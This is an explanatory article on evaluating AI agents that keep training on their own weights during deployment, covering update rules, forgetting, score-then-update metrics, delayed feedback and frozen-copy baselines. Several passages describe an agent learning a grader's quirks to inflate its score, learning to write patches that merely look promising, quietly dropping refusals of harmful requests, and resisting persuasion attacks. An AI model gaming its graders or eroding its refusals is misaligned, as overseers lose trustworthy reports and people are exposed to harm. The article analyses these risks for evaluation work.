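# Evaluating AI agents that update their weights during deployment

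## How deployed agents come to change their weights

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, and using the results to work out the next step. The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and once training stops, they determine how the model responds to a given input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers have mostly trained a model, picked a checkpoint, tested it, and served it to everyone until the next release. The test results stay informative because people use the same checkpoint the developer tested.

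Some operators now keep training their agents while people use them. Such an agent can learn a company's habits or stop repeating a mistake. It can also lose a skill or become more likely to help with something harmful, without anyone intending either change. Evaluating it means measuring what it gains and loses with each update, checking whether it stays safe, and comparing copies that have learned from different work.

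A coding agent at one software company will serve as a running example. During the day, engineers give it bugs to fix and features to write. The company logs every session: the request, the agent's edits and commands, the test results, and whatever the engineers kept, rewrote or complained about. At night, a training job uses the day's sessions to update the agent's weights, so the engineers work with a slightly different agent the next morning. The agent's deployment stream is the ordered sequence of its tasks, actions and feedback. Its update rule is the procedure that turns new experience into changed weights.

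### Weights, notes and adapters

Much of what looks like learning in a deployed agent doesn't change its weights. If an engineer types that the team indents with tabs, the agent complies for the rest of the session because the sentence is in its context, the text that the model processes each time it produces a word. The agent loses that information when the session ends, which *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* likens to amnesia. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights either. Many products save notes to a file and load them into later sessions, which preserves the information but still leaves the model's weights unchanged.

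*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts the places an agent can store a lesson into three layers, with the weights innermost, then external memory, then the context. The further out a lesson is stored, the easier it is to record and for a person to inspect, but the less reliably the agent recalls it. The survey also describes agents that summarise their experience and then silently undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

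The layers differ most in how easily an operator can undo a bad lesson. An operator can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. If the operator kept an older checkpoint, going back to it removes the pattern, but also everything useful the agent has learned since.

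An update need not change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model then computes with $W + BA$. The adapter holds 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. Hou and colleagues say such methods are popular in continual learning because training all the weights is expensive and makes new lessons more likely to interfere with old ones. An adapter is also easy to remove. But even a small adapter can change behaviour a great deal, so these updates still need to be tested.

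### How long a change lasts

For an evaluator, the most important fact about an update is how long it lasts. The shortest-lived updates come from test-time training that resets. Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. In the resetting form, some of the weights change while the model works on a single problem or document, and the operator restores the original weights before the next one. Some language models have a component built for this. In a design that Hou and colleagues call TTT-LM, the model adjusts a small set of weights as it reads a text, so that those weights store a compressed version of it.

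In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one hard programming problem at a time. They chose problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Training on the feedback from failed attempts found solutions as often as plain repeated sampling did, with a third as many attempts. Weights specialised for one problem have little obvious use on the next, so an operator would naturally discard them.

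An agent can instead make persistent updates along the deployment stream, training on each task as it arrives and on any feedback the task yields. The changed weights carry over to the next task and last until a later update overwrites them. The feedback does not have to come from a person. In TTRL, another method in the survey, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. When the majority is wrong, training would presumably reinforce the error.

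Some agents, like the nightly coding agent, are retrained periodically on logged traffic. A separate training job takes a batch of sessions, usually drawn from many users and filtered, and produces a new checkpoint. This checkpoint replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for the next round. The change persists, as in the task-by-task case, but the weights stay fixed between rounds, so someone can test the new checkpoint before users get it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the makers of the coding tool Cursor ship a retrained version of their model Composer as often as every five hours. They are also exploring versions for single organisations, which would be very close to the running example.

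Cursor is unusual, because as of late 2026 most deployed agents do not update their weights at all. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes today's leading models as frozen at deployment, with any apparent adaptation coming from prompts, retrieval, memory or tools. The workshop aims to establish a field, which is some reason for it to make the distinction between frozen and updating models a sharp one. Composer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because each checkpoint is fixed while people use it but the product can change several times a day.

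Commercial interest in updating weights during deployment is ahead of actual use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on agents that learn from use, including agents that only keep notes or revise their own instructions. According to the newsletter, routine weight updates are harder because teams first need answers about privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback. It suggests that these updates will probably become common first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Coding is an obvious candidate, since tests pass or fail and developers either accept a patch or rewrite it.

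### The update rules

Many experiments on learning agents use one of four update rules. The rules differ in where the training text comes from and how much information the feedback gives about each word in that text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations. The operator collects them, for example the versions of a function that engineers finally accepted, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in them. Researchers call this training off-policy because the demonstrations come from someone else and stay the same as the model changes. On-policy training uses text generated by the model being trained.

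Reinforcement learning swaps the demonstration for a score. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt earns a reward $r_i$. The rule then compares each attempt with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Say the coding agent tries a bug four times and one attempt passes the tests, scoring 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. Every token in an attempt carries the same advantage, including the perfectly good lines in a program that failed because of one bad one. And if all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.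 (This is the simplified form that Hübotter and colleagues use; the original also divides by the spread of the group's scores.)

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), their own method, tries to get more out of a failure. The model makes an attempt and receives feedback in words, such as an error message. The same model then processes its attempt again with the feedback in context, and this better-informed copy acts as the teacher. For each token, the rule compares the two probabilities:

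$$A_t = \log \frac{\text{probability with the feedback}}{\text{probability without it}}$$

If a token had a probability of 0.5 before the feedback and 0.05 after it, its advantage is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, the model wrote a function listing the numbers from 1 to n and was told not to include n. The second pass lowered the probabilities of only a few tokens, at the mistake. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved GRPO. In a separate set of science tests, however, GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. According to *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), GRPO follows the reward directly but spreads its signal evenly over the tokens, while SDPO gives detailed guidance whose quality depends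 on the self-teacher. The paper's method therefore uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones.

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) applies the same trick to demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the teacher copy a worked example, let the student copy answer without it, and train the student towards the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers. The teacher has to be good for this to work, and in their check on a tool-use task it was: the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the relevant demonstration in view. It also stayed fairly close to the original model. On KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two models assign identical probabilities, the teacher was 0.68 from the starting point, and a model trained by SFT was 1.26 away. (Hou and colleagues use the initials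 SDFT for a different method, in which the model first rewrites the training data in its own words.)

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost each one as the next began. Three skills is a short sequence, though, and the nightly coding agent would go through a few hundred updates in a year. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical comparison, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT on a single task. Shenfeld and colleagues did measure higher accuracy on new tasks with SDFT, so the theory may not capture everything. Still, an evaluator who tests only the newest skill could easily miss the main reason to prefer SDFT, which is that it keeps earlier skills.

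### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting is a drop in performance on something the agent could do before an update. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the severe form, which they called catastrophic interference. They trained a small neural network on addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on problems involving two. The network learned the new problems readily, but after a single round of training on them it could no longer answer the old problems properly.

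Forgetting happens because old and new skills share weights. An update lowers the error on the new material, but it doesn't account for damage to old skills unless the old material is also in the training data. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work by Shenfeld's group that ties the amount of forgetting to how far the model's probabilities on the new task move from their starting values, which is why the KL figures above matter. A lower score does not always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. The survey also cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which part of the loss was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but no longer reliably applied it.

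### What there is to test

A toy model shows why it matters whether updates persist. The model has a single weight, $w$, which starts at 0 and is also its answer to every question. The update rule moves $w$ halfway towards the right answer for the current task. The right answer is 1 for task A and −1 for task B.

With resetting, the model moves to 0.5 on A and to −0.5 on B, regardless of order. The starting weights and the update rule form one fixed procedure, which an evaluator can test like any other program, provided the test includes the training step. If the updates persist, the result depends on the order of the tasks. A followed by B leaves the weight at −0.25, and B followed by A leaves it at +0.25. The first order also shows forgetting, since the error on A falls from 1 to 0.5 after the model trains on A, then rises to 1.25 after it trains on B, which is higher than before any training.

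So a request to test the nightly coding agent is ambiguous. It could mean testing Tuesday's checkpoint, which is easy because a checkpoint is an ordinary fixed model. But a good result for Tuesday's weights may not hold for Friday's, and this is the Oxford essay's main argument that learning in deployment breaks safety evaluations.

An evaluation could also test the update rule, that is, whether training on a day's sessions tends to make this agent better, and with what drawbacks. One good week isn't enough evidence, so the evaluator has to run the rule on several streams of sessions, in more than one order and preferably from more than one starting checkpoint, and look at the spread of results.

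Or the company may want to know how the agent, users and updates behave together. This is the hardest to test because the agent influences its own training data. Suppose it handles database migrations badly in its first week. The engineers stop giving it migrations, so the logs stop containing any, and the nightly job has no examples for repairing the skill. Replaying old logs through the update rule would not reveal this, because the engineers in those logs were reacting to a different agent. The company has to watch the live system, or simulate engineers who change their requests in response to the agent.

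## Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

A company that runs a learning agent has test questions arriving all day, since every ticket an engineer files shows whether the agent can do the work. But the nightly job trains on those same tickets, and after that a good result on one of them may only show that the agent has already seen the answer. Score-then-update avoids this by fixing the order of events:

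1. A task arrives, and the agent attempts it with its current weights.
2. A grader, such as a test suite or an engineer, scores the attempt, and the evaluator records the score.
3. The update rule trains on the task, the attempt and the feedback.
4. The next task arrives, and the agent attempts it with the new weights.

The evaluator scores the agent on each task before the agent trains on it. This removes the need for a separate test set and keeps the test tasks as current as the agent's work. The nightly coding agent attempts a whole day's tickets, and the evaluator scores them, before the agent trains on any of them. Tuesday's scores still count for Tuesday's checkpoint, even if Wednesday's checkpoint would do better on the same tickets.

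The scheme comes from statistics, where Dawid (1984) set out the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. The word is short for "predictive sequential". A method forecasts each observation from the earlier ones before the real outcome arrives. As Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis*, the summary of a later tutorial, no observation contributes to its own forecast, which removes an obvious source of optimism. The approach also removes a subtler source, because earlier observations help to predict later ones but not the reverse. In cross-validation, the usual way to test a model on limited data, the evaluator trains on all but one part of the data, tests on the part left out, and rotates, so observation A helps to predict B and B helps to predict A.

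### The stream score

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, reduce the scheme to one number for agents. The agent makes $k$ attempts at task $j$, all with the same weights, and $s_{j,i}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The stream score $S$ is the average success rate over the $N$ tasks:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{j,i}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

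Each attempt runs in a fresh copy of the environment, so no attempt can benefit from another's result. The agent can see error messages and command output while it works, but it sees its grade only after the attempt ends. It may then get further rounds at the same task to give the update rule more training data, but these rounds don't count towards $S$.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds once on the first, twice on the second and third, and three times on the last. The scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so $S$ is 0.5. Now suppose an evaluator updates the same agent on each task before scoring it on that task, using the same update rule. The scores are 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.875. The extra 0.375 comes from practice on the test item. An update rule that only stored each answer could score close to 1 this way, but under score-then-update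 it would gain nothing unless a later task happened to have the same answer. Learning that carries over to new tasks can still raise scores under score-then-update, starting with the next task.

Some experiments include repeat attempts in the score. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give an agent five episodes of each task and average its success over all of them. Their method, StepLearn, stores lessons outside the model and doesn't change the weights. On a set of household tasks it averaged 84.0%, against 71.3% for the best competing method. This average may be a fair measure for an assistant that does the same chores every week, but four in five of the episodes came after the agent had already tried the task. The paper also reports first attempts separately, and StepLearn was ahead on those too in most settings.

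### Giving recent tasks more weight

$S$ treats the first task and the last alike, so the agent in the example gets 0.5 although it finished at 0.75. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, call the plain average pessimistic for this reason: it still includes the mistakes of early versions that nobody uses any more. One of their remedies is to average over a sliding window of the most recent tasks. The other is a fading average, which shrinks the weight of every old score a little whenever a new one arrives:

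$$M_i = \frac{x_i + \alpha x_{i-1} + \alpha^2 x_{i-2} + \dots}{1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots}$$

Here $x_i$ is the latest score and $\alpha$ is a number just below 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which is much lower than anyone would use in practice, the four scores in the example get weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the average rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. With a more realistic 0.999, the average mainly reflects roughly the last 1,000 tasks. The evaluator only has to store two running totals, the top and bottom of the fraction.

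An agent that changes every night makes it hard to choose how many recent results to average. Gama and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,000 independent pass-or-fail results to estimate a success rate to within about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 to get within 1 point. If the coding agent handles 50 tickets a day, 1,000 tickets take 20 working days, and the average then covers 20 different checkpoints. A shorter window describes the current agent better but gives a much noisier estimate. Extra attempts per ticket would help a little, but an engineer waiting for a patch usually wants only one.

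Forgetting old scores also makes it easier to catch a sudden change. Gama and colleagues simulated data streams whose underlying pattern switched partway through, and attached an automatic alarm to the running error rate. With the plain average, the alarm missed the change in seven of eight combinations of stream and learning program, and in the eighth it went off about 19,700 items late. A fading factor of 0.997 cut that delay to about 840 items. An alarm like this can go off either because the agent got worse or because the tickets got harder, which is one reason to run a frozen copy of the agent on the same tasks.

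### Weight updates and context on the same streams

Mirtaheri and colleagues used the protocol to find out whether an agent does better to learn in its weights, in its context or in both. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, 109 tasks from four environments:

- 22 reported issues in xarray, a Python library, from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark
- 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld, a simulated suite of apps
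- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a laboratory that the agent operates through text commands
- 44 faulty queries to a financial database, from BIRD-Critic-SQLite

Tasks within an environment share something an agent could learn, such as the layout of a codebase. Each method went through each environment in five random task orders, the same five for every method, which makes 20 streams. The agent made 16 attempts per task in each round, and only the first round counted.

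The weight updates trained a LoRA adapter that carried over from task to task. GRPO raised the mean stream score from the frozen agent's 28.8% to 37.0% and beat the frozen agent in 19 of the 20 streams. SDPO averaged 27.1%, slightly below the frozen agent.

| Mean stream score (%) | Frozen | GRPO | SDPO | Context only | Context + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray | 13.4 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
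| AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 44.8 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 27.8 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| All four | 28.8 | 37.0 | 27.1 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

SDPO's poor average comes mostly from AppWorld, where it lost 13 points. On xarray and ScienceWorld it did a little better than the frozen agent. These results still differ greatly from those of Hübotter and colleagues, who found that SDPO beat GRPO on competitive programming. But SDPO had three rounds of attempts per task here and updated the weights three times, while GRPO had two rounds and updated them eight times. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they are comparing complete recipes, so the result shouldn't be taken as a judgment of self-distillation in general.

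Learning in context did much better than either. The weights stayed frozen, and the agent's context held up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts from its earlier attempts. Four policies for choosing which transcripts to keep scored between 43.5% and 49.4%. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding transcripts once the space ran out. It gained over 20 points, compared with 8 for GRPO.

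The financial database, which had the longest streams, was the exception. GRPO alone did very slightly better there than the best context policy. One environment isn't enough to establish that length was the reason, but it is plausible, because an adapter can keep changing after space for transcripts runs out. A busy coding agent could get through 44 tasks in a day, so these streams are very short compared with a deployment.

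Combining context with GRPO gave the best overall result, 51.6%. That score is weak evidence on its own because it is only 2.2 points above context without GRPO, each figure has a standard error of a point or more, and the combination was picked as the best of 14 methods after the results were known. Stronger evidence is that adding GRPO raised the overall mean under all four context policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. The policy with the largest gain improved in all 20 streams, but the other three improved in only 13 or 14. On AppWorld, the best combination did worse than context alone.

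### Checks that the agent stopped making

The attempts also became shorter when the agent had old transcripts to work from. It searched the code less and looked up far less documentation, presumably because the transcripts already contained what it needed. But it also began to skip work that no transcript could replace. On the database tasks, the context-only agent increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running any query. When GRPO was included, querying also dropped at first, then rose back towards the frozen agent's level as the stream went on.

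One AppWorld task asks the agent to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, the context-only agent asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted. In another, the agent with GRPO calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests, read them back and then submitted. Over 16 attempts each, the context-only agent succeeded 10 times and the agent with GRPO succeeded every time. The context-only agent inspected the final state before submitting in 6.2% of attempts, compared with 43.8% for the agent with GRPO. GRPO restored these checks without restoring the unnecessary lookups.

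A possible explanation is that an agent picks up shortcuts from an old transcript along with everything else, whereas GRPO strengthens whatever led to a pass on the current task, and checking often leads to a pass. Mirtaheri and colleagues call this an interpretation. They didn't force or block any checks to see what would happen, and a check in the log doesn't prove that the agent used it. Still, the context-only agent checked less while its stream score went up, so anyone relying on the score alone would have missed the change in how it worked.

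### What a high stream score can hide

Each task appears once in the stream, so an agent loses points for forgetting old work only if similar work comes back. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier to show how severe this forgetting can be. It identified landmarks in a long series of photographs, and trained only its final layer, using only the most recent photographs. The classifier got 82% right when scored on each new batch before training on it, but at the end of the stream its accuracy on material from earlier in the stream was 5%.

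It could do this because photographs of the same landmark tend to arrive together. Hammoud and colleagues also tried a "blind" classifier that ignores the picture and repeats the previous correct answer. It scored 50%, while random guessing among the 10,788 landmarks would score about 0.01%. So scoring each task before updating prevents the agent from learning that task's answer before the test, but the previous task may have had the same answer. Similar software tickets also arrive together, for instance when one bad release breaks six things in the same way.

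The proposed remedy is to score the model on items slightly further ahead in the stream, using the shortest gap at which the blind classifier scores close to chance. Methods that kept and reused old material did best on this measure, reversing the ranking on the ordinary score. A company could do something similar by testing each new checkpoint on tickets from the following week. An easy first step would be to calculate how well the agent would score by repeating its last successful fix.

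The stream also contains only one kind of work. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had finished one environment with context and GRPO, turned off learning, and tested them in the other environments. Agents from all three other environments beat the frozen model on xarray and did worse than it on AppWorld. A company that lends its database agent to another team could get either result, and the original stream score doesn't predict which. They also tested the finished agents with their stored transcripts removed, leaving only the trained adapters. The AppWorld agent then did worse than the frozen model even on tasks it had trained on.

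Safety is missing from $S$ for a similar reason. A stream of ordinary coding tickets contains few or no harmful requests, so an agent could stop refusing them without affecting $S$. If the grader counts a refusal as a failed task, an agent that stopped refusing would even raise $S$.

The score also depends on the quality of the grader. In one database task, the grader rejected reasonable answers because it expected the rows in an order that the instructions didn't mention. One ScienceWorld task had an unreachable goal. Such faults lower every method's score at first, but an agent that trains on the grader's results can learn the grader's quirks, which would raise the stream score just as getting better at the job would.

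### Late and missing feedback

All of this assumes that the outcome of a task is known before the agent's next update, but at a software company it often isn't. Tests finish within minutes, but an engineer might take days to accept the patch, and a bug it introduced might not turn up for a month.

A late verdict should count toward the score of the checkpoint that made the attempt. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a paper on learning from data streams, does this with a queue that stores each item, the model's prediction when the item arrived, and the time the answer is due. Running the current checkpoint on the old ticket when the verdict arrives would be wrong, because that checkpoint may have since trained on feedback from related tickets.

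Nightly retraining fits a batch version of the scheme, which *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) calls interleaved chunks. The evaluator stores items until their answers arrive, then tests the agent on the whole chunk before training on it. *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that review corporate disclosures, uses a strict version of this procedure. It runs up to 16 tasks under the same version of the agent, with no company appearing twice in a batch. It locks the first-pass scores before preparing any feedback, and skips the update if a batch has missing assessments. Its agents learn by revising written instructions, but the same procedure would work for weight updates.

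Delayed feedback also makes the agent itself worse. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to tell where photographs were taken, and withheld the correct answers for a set number of steps. The model scored 20.2% with no delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of just 10 steps caused about half of that drop. So an update rule that has to wait weeks for feedback in real use will probably perform worse there than in a lab test with instant feedback.

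Some verdicts never arrive, and *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats these as answers with an infinite delay. Counting them all as failures would be unfair, and Gama and colleagues compute the error only on the items whose answers are known. Prati and de Faria (2026) explain in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that whether this is safe depends on why the other answers are missing. The evaluator just has less data if a random draw decides which items get a verdict, but the score is biased if the model's own output influences the choice.

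Suppose the coding agent writes 100 patches. Engineers test the 60 that look promising, and 54 pass. They discard the other 40 untested, although 10 of them would have passed. The pass rate is 90% for the tested patches but would be 64% for all 100. The nightly updates could make this worse by teaching the agent to write patches that look promising.

The company can correct the score by testing a random sample of the rejects. If it tests 8 of the 40 and 2 pass, it can estimate that a quarter of all the rejects were good, which gives 54 + 10 = 64 out of 100. Simply pooling the verdicts would give too high a score, 56 out of 68 or 82%, because the rejects would still have too little weight.

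Prati and de Faria also suggest a provisional score for items that are still waiting for a verdict. The evaluator takes the model's stated confidence, corrects it using past results, and replaces it with the real verdict when that arrives. If earlier patches that the model rated 80% likely to pass did so 60% of the time, a waiting patch with the same rating counts as 0.6. This works less well when the delay depends on the outcome. For example, crashes get reported within the hour, while quiet data corruption can take weeks, so the early verdicts are a biased sample. If most verdicts take longer to arrive than the averaging window lasts, the average is based mostly on the model's corrected confidence instead of real verdicts. Nightly retraining adds another problem, because the correction comes from older checkpoints and the newest one may be overconfident in a different way.

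## Running a frozen copy beside the learning agent

If the nightly coding agent passes 50% of its tickets in January and 62% in June, some or all of the 12-point gain may have come from something other than the nightly training. The engineers may have learned to write clearer tickets, or moved on to an easier project. Someone may have sped up the test suite, so that the agent runs out of time less often. An agent that stopped training in January would have benefited from these changes too.

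A falling score can mislead in the same way. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to keep following the rules in its instructions while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacks cut the untrained model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. A copy that trained while under attack, using a reinforcement-learning method called PPO, finished at 49.0%. The fair comparison is with the untrained model under attack, which the trained copy beat by 21.8 points, even though its score was slightly below the original 54.3%. Part of that lead comes from scenarios the copy had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, it averaged 37.6%, about 10 points ahead of the untrained model.

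### Gain and normalised gain

A frozen twin is a copy of the agent whose weights stay fixed and which attempts the same tasks as the learning agent. Let $L_t$ be the learner's score on task $t$, recorded before it trains on that task, and $F_t$ the twin's score. The gain on that task, and the average gain over $N$ tasks, are

$$g_t = L_t - F_t, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t = \bar{L} - \bar{F}$$

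Ticket difficulty affects both agents' scores, so most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the learning agent's pass rate rises from 50% in January to 62% in June, and the frozen copy, still using January's weights, passes 58% of June's tickets. The frozen copy has improved by 8 points without any training, so the learner's gain is 4 points, not 12. In the first days of January, the gain should be close to zero because the two agents are still nearly identical. A clear gap that early probably means their set-ups differ.

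Four points are harder to find when the twin already passes most tickets. Normalised gain divides by the room that the twin leaves below the maximum score $M$:

$$\frac{\bar{L} - \bar{F}}{M - \bar{F}} = \frac{62 - 58}{100 - 58} = \frac{4}{42} \approx 9.5\%$$

For pass-or-fail tickets, the denominator is the twin's failure rate. The twin fails 42 of every 100 tickets, and the learner fails a net 4 fewer. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to average results from tasks with very different scoring scales, and cites a 1998 survey of physics courses as a precedent from education research.

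The evaluator has to calculate the normalised gain from averages, because the denominator is zero on any single ticket that the twin passes. The normalised gain also exaggerates small differences near the top of the scale. If the twin scores 98 and the learner 96, it is −100%, although the learner is only 2 points behind. It's best to report the plain gain next to it.

### What has to match

The gain measures the effect of training only if training is the only difference between the two agents. The company therefore has to match:

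- the starting weights
- the prompts and tools, including any changes made during the year
- the memory, which covers notes, saved transcripts and files left over from earlier tasks
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the agent's choice of words, and the number of attempts
- the limits on time, steps and computing power per task
- the tasks, with the code repository in the same state and the same grader

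Prompts and tools can easily end up different between the learner and its twin, because someone who improves the learner's prompt may forget to update the twin's. If the program around the coding agent's model improves and the twin's doesn't, the company will credit that improvement to the weights. *DarwinX* (2026) reverses the arrangement by keeping the weights frozen while the program changes. It compares the old and new programs on the same tasks with the same checker, so any gain must come from the program.

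Differences in computing power can also distort the comparison, since an agent that tries for longer will often score higher without having learned anything. *Position* (2026) argues for agents that improve themselves between tasks, and its experiments separately cap the effort spent solving each task and the effort spent learning. The frozen copy needs only the cap on solving, because it doesn't learn.

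The comparison is noisy even when all conditions are matched. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran their frozen model twice on the same 44 database tasks, with 16 attempts at each task, and it scored 30.8% in one round and 26.8% in the other, a difference as large as the coding agent's whole gain.

Comparing the agents ticket by ticket helps a lot. Suppose that both attempt the same 1,000 tickets. They both pass 550 and both fail 350, the learner alone passes 70, and the twin alone passes 30. That gives 62% against 58%. Treated as two unrelated samples, the two rates have a gap with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain of 4 could be luck. In a paired comparison only the 100 tickets on which the agents differ add noise, and the standard error drops to about 1 point:

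$$\frac{\sqrt{70 + 30 - 40^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0099$$

This assumes that the tickets are independent. If many of them come from the same few bugs, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark around gain, so the tasks in each domain share some hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through them. Ordinary test questions wouldn't work, because solving one maths problem needn't help with the next, and a strong model could score well throughout without learning anything. Most domains also include planned changes along the way. Two or three experts in each field reviewed the tasks for realism and for whether experience should help.

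| Domain | Tasks | What an agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including silent ones | More channels become active in each stage |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Layout and test commands of a codebase | A second codebase replaces the first after 9 bugs |
| Disease survival | 20 | How patients' traits relate to survival | Five studies with different variables and biases |
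| Database questions | 40 | Table structure and data formats | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | The visible store rotates, and irrelevant data columns change |

In the database domain, column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs six queries to learn the layout gets 0.6, while one that remembers it and needs only one gets 0.93. The migration then adds a column of updated electronics prices and leaves the outdated one in place, so an agent that relies on its old notes will use outdated prices.

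Each system runs through the whole sequence twice, once with its experience carried over and once "stateless", with a reset after every task. Gain is the difference between the two runs.

All 12 systems in the published results learned through context or stored memory, without changing their weights. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, the public leaderboard, still lists the same 12. But the metric also works unchanged for weight updates, because it requires only one run that keeps its experience and one that doesn't. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) counts updated weights among the things a run may preserve and says tests of such methods are planned. Mirtaheri and colleagues have already made this comparison for weight updates. On their overall averages, GRPO's 8.2-point gain is a normalised gain of 11.5%.

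The best system on the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in context, was also one of the simplest. It had a normalised gain of 25.4%. ACE, a program that maintains a playbook of lessons, achieved 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost twice as much to run. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the patterns in them are still useful for interpreting a gain.

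An agent can show a large gain because its frozen copy performs poorly. In the disease domain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest score. Its forecasts were worse than predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients, and they were even worse without the notepad. A company choosing between agents should look at the score and the cost as well as the gain.

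Gain can also be negative. The same combination of model and notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands of poker, but 317 with its memory cleared between hands. In the bug-fixing domain, which is closest to the running example, 4 of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without.

The bug-fixing results also show how noise in the stateless baseline can affect a ranking. Asawa and colleagues averaged most systems over five runs with experience, but ran the stateless version only once. Five of the systems used GPT-5.4, and their stateless totals ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19. Some of that spread may be real, since the programs around the model differ. ACE had the highest total with experience, 11.6, and a gain of 1.6. Mem0, a memory program, had a lower total of 11.1 but a gain of 3.0, because its stateless run happened to be the weakest of the five. The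 published error margins for gain are identical to those for the score, so they leave out the baseline's noise.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) uses the same six domains, but compares every method with a single stateless baseline per model, averaged over five runs. Because the methods share a baseline, chance variation in its score can't change their ranking. But the baseline lacks each method's own prompts and surrounding program, so differences in those count as gain. A company with a single agent can avoid this trade-off by running a fully matched frozen copy several times.

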